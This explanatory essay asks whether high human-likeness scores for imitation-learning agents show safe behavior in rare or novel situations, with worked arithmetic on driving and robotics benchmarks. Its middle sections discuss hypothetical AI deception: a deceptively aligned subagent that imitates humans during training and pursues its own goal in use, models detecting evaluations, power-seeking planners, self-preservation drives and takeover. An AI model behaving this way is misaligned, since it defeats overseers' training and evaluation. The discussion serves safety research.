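# Whether average-case resemblance to human behavior certifies bounded behavior in rare situations

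## Imitation agents, human-likeness scores and rare situations

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train a machine to act by copying recorded behavior, usually that of people. Engineers use it for cars, robot arms, video-game players and software that works a mouse and keyboard. It suits tasks that people do well but cannot easily write down as rules. Considerate driving is one example, and many recordings of it exist.

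Developers often report how well the copying worked as a human-likeness score, which is any number for how closely an agent's behavior matches recorded or judged human behavior. One simple score is the share of moments at which the agent picks the action the person picked. These scores come mostly from ordinary moments, so a high score may not show that the agent has a person's limits in unusual ones, where the concern is that it could do things no person would do.

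### Copying one action at a time

The *demonstrator* is the person or population whose behavior an agent copies, and the *imitator* is the agent trained to act as the demonstrator would. The *state* is the situation in which the imitator chooses an action. For a car, it includes the road, nearby traffic and the car's speed. The imitator receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run.

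The most direct way to build an imitator is behavior cloning, which treats acting as a prediction problem. The training program takes a recorded state, asks the policy for its probabilities, and adjusts the policy so that the action the person really took becomes more probable. The usual objective, which Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, write out in full, is to make this quantity small:

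loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(a | s)

N is the number of recorded steps, π is the policy, and the sum runs over every recorded pair of a state s and the action a that the person took in it. A step's loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for crashes, goals or harm. It also averages over recorded steps, so a state that appears once in the recordings gets the weight of one step, however much depends on it.

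### When nobody recorded the actions

Behavior cloning requires a record of the person's actions. A car's computer can log the steering angle, but most recordings of human activity are plain video, which doesn't show the person's hands or record their keystrokes. The common remedy is an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a person will do next, because the later frames show the action's result.

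The AI company OpenAI made the method work at scale in Minecraft, an open-ended block-building game. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to play the game, logged their keyboard and mouse inputs, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the players' actions from video. The model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy on contractor play held back from training. The team then used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of web video and trained an agent to imitate them. The agent used the game's ordinary mouse and keyboard controls at 20 actions a second.

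By 2026 the same method had spread well beyond one game. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, an agent built by Standard Intelligence. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of labeled screen recordings and used it to label a corpus of 11 million hours. FDM-1 learned from part of that corpus to predict the next key press or mouse movement, at 30 frames a second and without starting from a language model. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it could steer a real car around a block in San Francisco through a web interface. Pan, the Minecraft agent in Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), also learns mostly from video without action labels and needs only a smaller dataset that has them. Pan is a less pure case of imitation because a later frame of each training video serves as the goal for the earlier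 part, and the agent learns to reach such goals. Pantograph hopes that reinforcement learning on video, in which an agent learns from success at a goal, may eventually produce superhuman models. The more an agent learns this way, the less its training aims to make it resemble people.

Imitation learning can also begin without knowing the real actions. Schmidt and Jiang trained an inverse dynamics model to compress the change between two frames into a short code, called a *latent action*, and a second model to predict the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Because the code is too small to hold a whole picture, it tends to hold what the player did. A policy can then learn to predict these codes, and a small decoder turns them into button presses. In tests on 16 simple video games, with about 200 labeled steps, the decoded policy beat an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement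 learning for 4 million steps.

Researchers have since applied latent actions to robot arms. Hsu and Stone (2026), in *ELA*, gave a robot learner 50 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tabletop tasks, only five of them labeled with actions. A standard cloning method using only those five succeeded 31% of the time, and adding latent actions from the other 45 raised that to 54%. But when they trained all the parts together in the obvious way, the latent action codes drifted toward whatever was easiest to predict, even where that made them worse for controlling the robot. A low prediction error on latent actions may therefore partly reflect how easy they are to predict.

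Human-likeness scores are less informative when the human actions they use are inferred rather than recorded. VPT's inferred labels are wrong for about one keypress in ten, so agreement with them cannot reveal a departure from human behavior that happens once in 100,000 steps. There is also little reason to expect the labels to be most accurate in unusual situations. Baker and colleagues trained their labeler once and then left it fixed, reasoning that the contractors' play had reached most of the relevant parts of the game, but the parts it did not reach are likely to be the unusual ones.

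### Running the agent

There are two basic ways to test an imitator. The easier one is to show it recorded states and compare its choices with the person's. The next state always comes from the recording, so a mistake has no consequences. In a *closed-loop test*, the agent acts, and its own actions determine the states it meets next. Real-world use is always closed-loop. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) base their whole account on the fact that a robot's actions change both its surroundings and what its sensors will report next.

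A cloned policy's prediction error on recorded demonstrations can be a poor guide to how it performs when it runs. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) put each version of a robot-chess policy through 1,000 closed-loop trials of moving a piece. The version with the lowest prediction error on held-out demonstrations never succeeded. In a milder case, VPT's Minecraft agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early tool in the game, in hour-long runs of 72,000 actions each, while the human contractors made 5.44. The agent's prediction error on the contractors' recordings also began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but its play showed no notable decline. These are failures of skill that caused no harm, but they still count against treating a score on recorded states as a description of what the agent does when it runs.

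Part of the reason is *distribution shift*, which means that some states occur more or less often in use than they did in training or testing. The shift can come from the environment, as when a car trained in a dry city is driven in a snowy one, or from the agent's own actions. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes an agent trained to imitate human players of a table game in which each side moves a peg to strike a ball. The agent tracked the ball and reacted when it changed direction. But when a collision knocked its peg into a part of the board where the human players had never been, the agent had no example of how to get back and drifted to the wall. Its peg spent its time along the edges of the board, where the human players' pegs did not go.

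### Rare states and novel states

The peg against the wall differs from other kinds of unusual situations because the data contained no human behavior in the wall region. A *novel state* is a state for which there is no human data. A *rare state* is one that people do encounter, but so seldom that it makes up a tiny share of the data. For a driver, a mattress sliding off the truck ahead is a rare state. It has happened to people, and some of them recorded it, so a researcher could collect the clips and compare the imitator's behavior with theirs. More data helps with rare states, at least in principle.

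A score that measures agreement with recorded human behavior is undefined in a novel state, because there is no recorded behavior to compare with. The best anyone can do is ask what a person would have done. Sometimes that question has a fairly clear answer, but it hardly makes sense when no person could be in the situation, as with a driver who has to coordinate with 999 exact copies of themselves.

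A state that is ordinary for people can be novel for an imitation agent if it is missing from the training data. Computer users often see the screen lag behind the mouse, but Standard Intelligence notes that FDM-1 had never encountered lag in training. The company's engineers worked to cut the delay in their test machines to 11 milliseconds so that the agent would run in conditions similar to those it was trained on.

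Curating a dataset also changes which situations are rare in it. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of gameplay videos in which an on-screen picture of a controller showed the player's inputs. A model trained on the raw collection did nothing too often, because players do nothing much of the time. The team therefore kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something in at least half of the time steps, which removed 45% of the data. This was a sensible fix, but it also made situations in which a good player sits still and waits rarer in training than in play.

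*Tail behavior* means what an agent does in rare and novel states, and the very unlikely things it does in ordinary ones.

### Bounded and predictable

People who hope that an imitator will have human limits may be hoping for *bounded behavior* or *predictable behavior*. Behavior is bounded if the probability of a named bad event has a stated upper limit under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that a vehicle enters a crossing against a red light less than once in a million crossings, in daylight, in a particular city. A higher rate under those conditions would make the claim false. Behavior is predictable if someone can correctly forecast what the agent will do in a new state by asking what a person would do there.

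Human-like behavior and bounded behavior can each occur without the other. A mechanical limiter can keep a robot arm from pushing harder than a child can, even if the arm flails in ways no person would. A perfect clone of a city's drivers could be predicted very well by asking what a driver would do. But it would also run red lights as often as those drivers do, and nobody could state a limit until someone measured that rate.

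An imitation agent can also be hard to predict because it copies a kind of action without copying the situations in which people take it. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that a clone trained on 1,700 human games matched people where the data were dense. Like people, it sometimes played cards that nobody had hinted at, but it did so in different situations. An observer who tried to predict these risks by asking what a person would do would often have been wrong. This was plain cloning on a fairly small dataset, so the result does not show that larger imitators share the fault.

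### One step in 100,000

A hypothetical agent chooses an action ten times a second. It does exactly what a person would do in every ordinary state, but does the wrong thing in a set of rare states that make up 1 step in 100,000. Its per-step agreement with people is therefore 99.999%, which would look excellent in a results table.

At ten steps a second, 100,000 steps take 10,000 seconds, so the agent meets one of the bad states about every 2.8 hours on average. A thousand such agents running all day take 864 million steps and meet about 8,640 bad states. At FDM-1's 30 frames a second, with one action per frame, a single agent would meet one in under an hour on average.

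These figures rest on two simplifications. They treat each bad step as a separate event, but in practice bad steps tend to come in runs. If every encounter lasted five seconds, or 50 steps, the same agreement figure would mean one encounter per agent in nearly six days, and about 173 a day across the thousand agents. The figures also assume that bad states are as common in use as they were in the test. If they are ten times as common, and each bad step again counts as a separate event, each agent meets one about every 17 minutes. No one could detect that increase from the original 99.999% figure.

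The agreement percentage also doesn't measure how the agent goes wrong in those states. It would be the same whether the agent braked a little late or accelerated into a crowd, and whether it did something a tired person would do or something no person has ever done. It would also be the same for an agent that had no special bad states but had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something wrong in every state.

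If the 99.999% agreement figure is accurate and we know nothing else about the agent, what can we conclude about its behavior in those states?

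## The safety argument from imitation and what it requires

The agreement figure alone does not show how an agent will behave in rare situations. People who expect human-like limits there also assume that an agent which copies people this closely has learned how people act in general and will keep acting that way in new situations. Cohen and Hutter (2025) explicitly defend a version of that assumption in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They write about human extinction, but the same reasoning would apply to smaller harms.

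### The argument

Cohen and Hutter consider a very capable learning algorithm whose only training is to imitate humans. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, meaning control that leaves everyone else defenseless. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took such control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
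3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
4. So an advanced imitator would very likely not do this.

The conclusion covers only extinction, and an imitator could do a great deal of damage short of that. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible, which they consider much more dangerous. They also think the burden of proof shifts to anyone who predicts a catastrophe, because training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from humans. That person should have to defend every step of how it would happen.

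A car company could use the same argument to conclude that its self-driving car won't drive through a closed railway barrier. It would argue that human drivers almost never do this, that a car that did would be a bad copy of a human driver, and that its car is a good copy.

Both cases depend heavily on what "imitates well" means. During training, it means a low average loss on recorded steps. Nobody has recorded a person with a real chance to take control of humanity, so such states contribute nothing to the loss, and a state recorded once in a billion steps contributes almost nothing. Anyone who saw a takeover could easily tell it from human behavior, but testers observe behavior only in the states they test.

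The argument works only if the imitator imitates well in states that nobody has recorded. Cohen and Hutter base this claim on how learning algorithms choose between explanations, not on a score. A good learner looks for a simple explanation that fits all its data, and "these actions come from humans on Earth" is simple, fits the data and is true. An agent that has settled on this explanation should go on acting like a human in a new state. Critics doubt that training would lead an agent to this explanation.

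### A planner that agrees with people on the data

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes one way imitation learning could go wrong. If a developer trains a flexible model to imitate human decisions, and the training favors simple explanations, the model should come to approximate the process that produces those decisions, which involves planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the model may contain a planner whose aims or limits differ from the person's. Such a planner could be dangerous because power and self-preservation are useful for almost any aim.

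Krueger's example is a person who plans only a certain number of steps ahead, or cares about success only up to a point. The learner might infer the same kind of planning without the limit. Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock for the next season. A planner that looked a century ahead might place most of the same orders, and act differently only when it could buy up every supplier. Krueger was not sure how serious the problem was. He noted that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless, and that developers could choose models that are unable to plan in this way.

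Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that a learner has to explain its whole dataset, and a model that acts like a human in most contexts but like a perfect optimizer in a few special ones is a cumbersome explanation. They add that no one could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people can't recognize which actions are optimal. If "optimal" means taking over the world to be sure of success, they argue, then no human has ever acted optimally in any context, and even very careful people are easy to distinguish from an agent that does.

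This is a good reply to the fear of a perfect optimizer, but a weaker one to Krueger's own example of a planner with the wrong time horizon. That planner follows one rule everywhere instead of mixing human and inhuman parts, and it fits the data worse only if the data include decisions on which the wrong and right horizons disagree. There may be many of these, since someone who planned for the next century would probably save, borrow and insure differently on ordinary days too. Cohen and Hutter add that if a slightly different model would explain the data better, an advanced algorithm will probably find it. But training can correct an error only if the error worsens the fit to the data. If planners with the right and wrong horizons differ only in states that nobody recorded, only the learner's preference for simplicity can decide between them, and a planner without a time limit may well be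 the simpler one.

Krueger returned to the point in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that proposed using imitators to prevent dangerous AI. He said he feared superhuman planning, not roughly human planning with slightly wrong goals. Another participant replied that a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many hypotheses and updates the weights as data arrive, would almost immediately rule out a planner that tries to conquer the world, because the human in the data never tries to do this. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but said he was picturing a neural network. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the human restrictions on planning, which would leave a dangerous period. If he is right, restrictions that matter only in rare states could be among the last it learns, since few training steps would teach them.

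### Indistinguishable to whom

A commenter on Krueger's post stated more exactly what the imitator must achieve. It should be indistinguishable from the actual human "on this distribution" to a specified class of discriminators with specified information. A discriminator is a program that predicts whether the person or the imitator chose the actions it is given. Some methods train an imitator directly to make a discriminator mistake its actions for the person's. The safety argument is then that the person accepts correction from the people in charge, and an imitator that didn't would act differently, so the discriminator would detect it.

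The commenter imagined a person who could seize an AI lab by force but never does. A discriminator would not have to be very capable to predict that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either. Subtler ways of taking control would be harder to detect, so for those the commenter wanted a discriminator that can inspect the imitator's internal states and is at least as capable as the imitator.

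This version of the argument does use a human-likeness score, which is the share of a discriminator's guesses that are correct. A share near 50% means that the discriminator can't tell the imitator from the person. But this result holds only for the states in the distribution, weighted by how often they occur there. The agent in the earlier example went wrong in 1 step in 100,000, so a discriminator that examined 1,000 of its steps would have about a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. The commenter accepted that showing that the discriminator's judgment holds up in new situations would require a further argument.

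Krueger doubted that developers would reach this ideal. He replied that indistinguishable imitation might become possible in the future, but he didn't expect it by any particular date. He was concerned about the systems people would try to build in the coming decades, which would presumably imitate humans less exactly.

### Good behavior in training, different behavior in use

An agent might also match people throughout training because doing so serves some other goal. This idea, called *deceptive alignment*, comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, the trained network contains a goal-directed "subagent" that believes three things: that it is part of a program running on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how training changes it, and that its outputs in use will affect the world. Such a subagent would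 output what a human would do during training, so that training would not change its goal, and then pursue that goal once in use.

This agent is defined to predict the recorded actions as well as a sincere imitator does, so no score on those recordings could distinguish the two. The dispute is therefore over whether training would ever produce such an agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper drew its examples from reinforcement learning and claimed only that deceptive alignment could happen. They also give two replies.

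One argument is that nothing the subagent observes would lead it to the three beliefs. It exists only because it helps the network predict human actions, and it can do that while treating the network's computation as its whole world, which ends when the prediction comes out. Believing in a lasting outside world that its outputs can change would add complexity without improving accuracy. Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning against an older argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who worried that a part of the network that decides where to direct attention would seize control of humanity to make better predictions.

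Cohen and Hutter also reply that the subagent's only useful job during training is to approve the answer from the part of the network that must work out what a human would do. They remark that a rock could do this job. Every training step adjusts the network's numbers to improve its predictions, and the subagent cannot steer those adjustments away from itself because it can only approve the answer or not. Over time, training should replace it with a fixed "yes" or use its capacity for something more useful.

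Cohen and Hutter are less sure of this second reply, because it depends on how developers build the network. The reply is harder to defend if the subagent and the part that imitates share the same weights. Even then, they expect the unused function to fade. They compare it to a network trained to identify both pictures and audio, which would lose its skill with audio if the audio training stopped.

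More recent evidence somewhat weakens the reply about beliefs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated, and possibly when they are being trained, and can adjust their behavior accordingly. Much of this evidence comes from language models also trained with rewards, so it doesn't show that a pure imitator would scheme. But it makes it harder to assume that a network will never learn to distinguish a test from real use. An agent trained only on road video and steering angles probably has less information for learning this distinction than one trained on text about AI. The reply about training predicts that the subagent will fade but not how quickly, so training could end before it does.

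### Three claims behind the score

A developer may skip these disputes about training, point to a high human-likeness score, and conclude that the agent is safe in rare and novel states. That conclusion needs three claims to be true:

- The imitator matches people in those states.
- People are themselves safe in them.
- "What a person would do" has an answer there, even if the agent has speed, copies or powers that no person has had.

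Recordings of human behavior can show whether the imitator matches people in rare states, but only if someone scores the agent on those states separately. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a defender of imitation said the major remaining hurdle for self-driving cars was "the modeling of humans in relatively rare situations." Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that an imitator of humans will behave well in every situation.

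In novel states there are no recordings of human behavior to check against, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even keeping a reward-seeking agent close to an ideal Bayesian imitator does not reliably bound what it does.

### Humans as safe demonstrators

A perfect match would also reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose one driver in 10,000 responds to a certain emergency by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. A perfect copy of the driving population would do the same in one such emergency out of 10,000. The thousand agents in the earlier example met about 8,640 rare states a day. If each of those were this emergency, the fleet would make this mistake about six times a week. Its human-likeness score would still be perfect, and fixing the fault would lower it slightly.

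Cohen and Hutter's argument requires less than this, only that very few people would accept human extinction. Geoffrey Miller disputed even this in a comment on a forum post, also titled *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, in which Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of their paper. Miller replied that many people do want human extinction or death on a huge scale, and named religious extremists and radical environmentalists among others. Accurate imitation of such people would make an agent dangerous.

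Grilo answered that such groups won't be the ones training the most powerful models, and that calling for human extinction is very different from being willing to bring it about alone. The second point seems right, but the first helps less than it appears to, because a developer with ordinary values can still train a model on data from people who lack those values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this point about language models, which pick up malicious behavior because they learn to predict every type of person in their training text.

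Developers could instead choose whom to copy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) attributes the safety of imitation to the fact that its outputs come only from "safe humans". *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording a group of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Such screening should keep out most of the people Miller had in mind. It helps less with emergencies, because nobody has seen how the chosen people behave in one. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* doubted that humans, and therefore imitations of them, are safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Researchers would have to study the people as well as the agent to find out, and they could do this for many emergencies. Crash investigators, for example, already know a lot about what drivers do in the last seconds before a collision.

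### Speed, copies and powers no person has had

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, perhaps because nobody wanted it enough or because nobody could get it. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Grilo's post, agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but found their argument weak, because he thought people had plainly lacked the ability. He wrote that "we have zero data" on what a person would do with such power.

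Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they have enough to dominate the world, and that people tend to gain power gradually, as a good imitator would. Barnett answered that gradual gains reflect what people can do, not what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get and spend it. But he was fairly confident that the vast majority would not want to cause extinction.

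Barnett's argument about control is more convincing, because history can't show that people would decline a power that none of them was ever offered. Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction holds up better, because extinction would kill a person's own family and friends. But that claim is a judgment about human character, and a score computed from recorded behavior could neither confirm nor refute it.

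Many human limits lie outside a person's policy. People get tired, have only one body, take hours to read a contract and need others to cooperate with them. Behavior cloning may pick up habits that these limits have shaped, but it doesn't reproduce the limits. *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests learning the policy of a household of people at a computer, then deliberately removing some of the limits by running very many copies much faster than a human thinks, perhaps enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

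At 100 times human speed, a 40-hour working week takes 24 minutes. The people in the house never had to make decisions at that speed, or with thousands of copies of themselves to call on. Their behavior in those conditions would depend on how long they had had to adjust, what they believed about the other copies, and whether they still thought of themselves as the same person. Two people who knew them well could predict different behavior, and no experiment on the household could show who was right.

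Pure imitation limits some capabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that there is no reason to expect an imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter consider an imitator continuing a story in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world. They argue that the imitator would produce a story and not a working plan, because the human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the real world.

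The operator decides how fast the agent runs and how many copies there are. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, expect training on human output to pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and warn that those drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman capabilities. An operator who runs one copy at human speed, in a job that people already do, can usually work out what a person would do, and could also have the agent ask for help when it is unsure. With ten thousand fast copies, there may be no answer to what a person would do, even though each copy's human-likeness score is unchanged.

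## How human-likeness scores weigh common and rare situations

A high human-likeness score can show that an imitator matches people in rare states only if a mistake in those states would lower the score noticeably. Whether it would depends on what the developer measures and how they average the results. For agents that act without language, developers mostly compare the agent's next action with the person's, measure the distance between whole trajectories, ask people to judge video clips, or combine several features of behavior into one number. The agent from the earlier example, which goes wrong in 1 step in 100,000, would score well on all four measures.

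### Matching the next action

The 99.999% agreement in that example is a next-action accuracy, so the agent's bad states lower it by only 0.001 percentage points. Accuracies in driving are far too low for anyone to notice a loss that small. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the movements a road user can make at each step into 169 options, and its best version picked the recorded option 46% of the time. Many of the misses are presumably harmless, because a driver can often speed up slightly more or slightly less with the same result, but accuracy counts them the same as fatal misses.

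Log-likelihood measures the probability the agent gave to the person's action, rather than whether their actions matched. Its negative is the loss that behavior cloning minimizes in training. A rare state can affect log-likelihood more than accuracy because the loss at a single step has no upper limit. If the agent gave the person's action a probability of one in a million, the loss at that step would be 13.8. But if this happened at only 1 step in 100,000, it would add just 0.00014 to the average loss.

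For comparison, Wang and colleagues reported losses to two decimal places, and their models' loss on held-out driving fell from 1.60 to 1.49 as the models grew from 0.8 million to 11.6 million parameters. To raise its average loss by 0.01, the agent in the example would have to give the person's action a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ in its bad states.

Log-likelihood also does not measure where the rest of the probability goes. If the agent gives the person's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 goes to braking a little early or to swerving into oncoming traffic.

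### Distances between trajectories

Another approach is to run the agent and measure how far its trajectories are from human ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, did this with a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen and moves a ball. Their method, MAQ, condenses short stretches of recorded human movement into a small set of building blocks, and a reinforcement learning agent must act by choosing among them. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, added a second, finer level of building blocks (HiMAQ) and kept the same tasks, recordings and measures.

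Both papers use two distances. *Dynamic time warping* lines up two sequences by stretching or compressing parts of them until they match as closely as possible, then adds up the differences that remain. The researchers average this over every pairing of a human trajectory with an agent trajectory. *Wasserstein distance* ignores order. It treats the agent's states as a pile of earth and the human states as another pile, and measures how much earth one would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. The researchers compute each distance once for states and once for actions, and then rescale it:

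score = 1 − (agent distance − human distance) / (random distance − human distance)

The human distance is measured between human trajectories, and the random distance comes from an agent that acts at random. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the human recordings as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer than random behavior. A negative score means it is further from the recordings than random behavior is. One ordinary reinforcement learning agent opened the door 43% of the time but scored −0.39 for the order of its states. The best MAQ agent on this task scored 0.84 and opened the door 93% of the time.

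Unlike accuracy, these scores account for how far the agent strays, but averaging still makes rare states almost invisible. A state adds to the Wasserstein distance roughly its share of the steps multiplied by its distance from human states. On the door task, the human distance for states was about 3.0 and the random distance was about 8.4. Suppose 1 step in 100,000 landed in a bad state 100 units away from anything a person did, which is far more than the random agent's average. Those steps would add about 0.001 to the distance and take about 0.0002 off the score. By comparison, the best MAQ agent's score on this measure had a standard deviation of 0.05 across three training runs.

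Distance is also a poor measure of harm. A hand that stops a centimeter short of a glass has followed nearly the same path as one that knocks it over. Dynamic time warping penalizes timing errors especially lightly, since braking half a second late is the right sequence of actions with one part stretched.

The hammer task shows that these scores can depend very little on the outcome. One MAQ agent scored 0.92 for its actions and never drove the nail in, while the matching HiMAQ agent scored 0.94 and succeeded 87% of the time. Part of the MAQ agents' trouble was a time limit. The human demonstrators took 451 steps on average, but the simulator stopped the agents after 200. When Guo and colleagues gave a different MAQ agent 450 steps, its success rate rose from 56% to 72%. Still, the two action scores alone gave no reason to expect such different results.

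The comparison also uses very little human data. Each task has 25 recordings, all of successful attempts, and Guo and colleagues used 22 for training and three for testing. To test whether an agent handles a slipping hammer as a person would, they would need one of those three recordings to show the hammer slipping and the person recovering to finish the job.

### Clips for human judges

In both papers, evaluators also watched pairs of clips, one of a human and one of an agent, and picked which was the human. Nineteen evaluators mistook the best MAQ agent for the human 39% of the time, and 22 evaluators mistook the best HiMAQ agent for the human 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

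In the 2025 study, each evaluator saw each agent once per task, for a total of 76 clips per agent. Each clip had at most 200 steps, so the clips covered at most 15,200 steps per agent, and a fault that occurs in 1 step in 100,000 would have about a 14% chance of appearing. In the 2026 study, Luqman and colleagues recorded 25 runs of each agent on each task, ranked them by success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the best five. That left 20 different clips per agent, or at most 4,000 steps, which lowers the chance to about 4%. The ranking would also tend to remove runs in which the agent behaved strangely.

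### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The remaining kind of score combines several measurements into one number, and some of those measurements can cover dangerous events. A widely used example in driving is the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that the self-driving car company Waymo started in 2023.

Developers test self-driving software in simulators, which need other road users. If they replay recorded traffic, the recorded cars can't react to the car under test. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that this makes the recorded cars look much more aggressive than real drivers, while simple rule-based drivers give way too easily. The challenge asks for behavior between these extremes and defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behavior. Waymo's official challenge page, *Sim Agents*,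 also calls this a distribution matching problem. A low collision rate would not be enough to show realism, because a simulated car can achieve one by never moving.

The scoring works as follows:

1. An entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, at ten steps a second. Each of these simulated futures is a *rollout*.
2. A program computes nine features for each road user it scores. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe other road users: the distance to the nearest object, the time to a collision at current speeds, and whether a collision happened. Two describe the road: the distance to its edge and whether the road user left it.
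3. For each feature, the program sorts the simulated values into a histogram. With 32 rollouts of 80 steps each, there are 2,560 values for speed.
4. The program looks up the probability that the histogram gives to what the person really did. If the person was driving at 10 meters per second at some step, and 20% of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin, the probability for that step is 0.2.
5. It averages these probabilities over time, on a logarithmic scale, and then takes a weighted average over the features and a plain average over the scenes.

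In symbols, the likelihood m of one feature in one scene, for a single road user, is

m = exp[(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ)]

where T is the number of recorded steps, xₜ is the person's value at step t, and p is the probability from the histogram. The final score is

score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ × mᵢⱼ

where N is the number of scenes, mᵢⱼ is the likelihood of feature j in scene i, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1.

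Even an exact copy of the human recording scores less than 1, because the histogram pools all the time steps. A driver who brakes to a stop passes through many speeds, so each speed has a fairly low probability even if the copy brakes identically. Montali and colleagues chose this method so that entrants would not have to reproduce the exact timing of every movement.

Collisions and road departures are scored differently from speed because each either happens in a rollout or doesn't. If the person did not crash, the likelihood is roughly the share of the 32 rollouts in which the simulated driver didn't crash either. Montali and colleagues gave these two features twice the weight of any other "in the interest of promoting safety". Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* analyzes a version of the score in which each has a weight of 25%.

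Waymo changed the score again in 2025. It added a tenth feature that measures whether a vehicle ran a red light, and it limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles.

### What moves the realism score

Cornelisse built several artificial agents to find out what affects the score. On a set of scenes in which no human trajectory contained a collision or a road departure, 32 exact copies of the human recording scored 0.820, which is effectively the maximum. A policy that moved at random scored 0.454. Other published scores fall between these two, but the comparison is rough because they come from different scenes and versions of the score. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses hand-written rules. Pei, Shi and Shen's learned model, described in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style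 Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), led the 2025 ranking with 0.7858 when they submitted it.

Cornelisse then marked one collision in each of the 32 copies and changed nothing else. The score fell from 0.820 to 0.57 because the collision likelihood, which carries a quarter of the total weight, dropped from about 1 to about 0.

When Cornelisse instead marked a collision at every time step of a single copy, the score hardly changed. The program checks only whether a rollout contains a collision, so one bad rollout lowers the score by about 1/32 of 0.25, or 0.008. The drop is the same whether two cars touch briefly or the simulated driver crashes continuously for eight seconds. These collisions were only marks in the data. A real crash would also change the speeds and distances, so it would lower the score somewhat more.

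An agent that copied people perfectly but crashed in one rollout out of 32 would lose only 0.008 from its score, even though it would crash about once every four minutes of driving. By this arithmetic it would still score about 0.81, which is higher than the model that led the 2025 ranking.

The recordings also contain errors. Cornelisse checked 5,000 random scenes from Waymo's training data and found a collision in 4.2% of the human trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. Because the data show ordinary driving, Cornelisse concludes that the collisions are almost certainly labeling errors, and also counts the road departures as false positives. An agent gets a full score on these features only if it appears to crash or leave the road where the recorded person appeared to.

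To see how much this matters, Cornelisse scored an agent that followed the human trajectories exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th out of 36 at the time. With a weight of 25% on each feature, labeling errors at these rates would lower the score by about 0.05, so some of the gap from 0.820 probably comes from the different set of scenes. Even so, removing apparent crashes from an agent's behavior can lower its realism score.

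Penalizing a faultless driver is partly justified in a traffic simulator. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers exist, and that entrants who remove every collision from their simulations cut off the tail of the distribution. A self-driving car that has encountered only perfect drivers in simulation could perform badly on a real road. But this reasoning doesn't apply to labeling errors, which don't help simulated drivers reproduce distraction.

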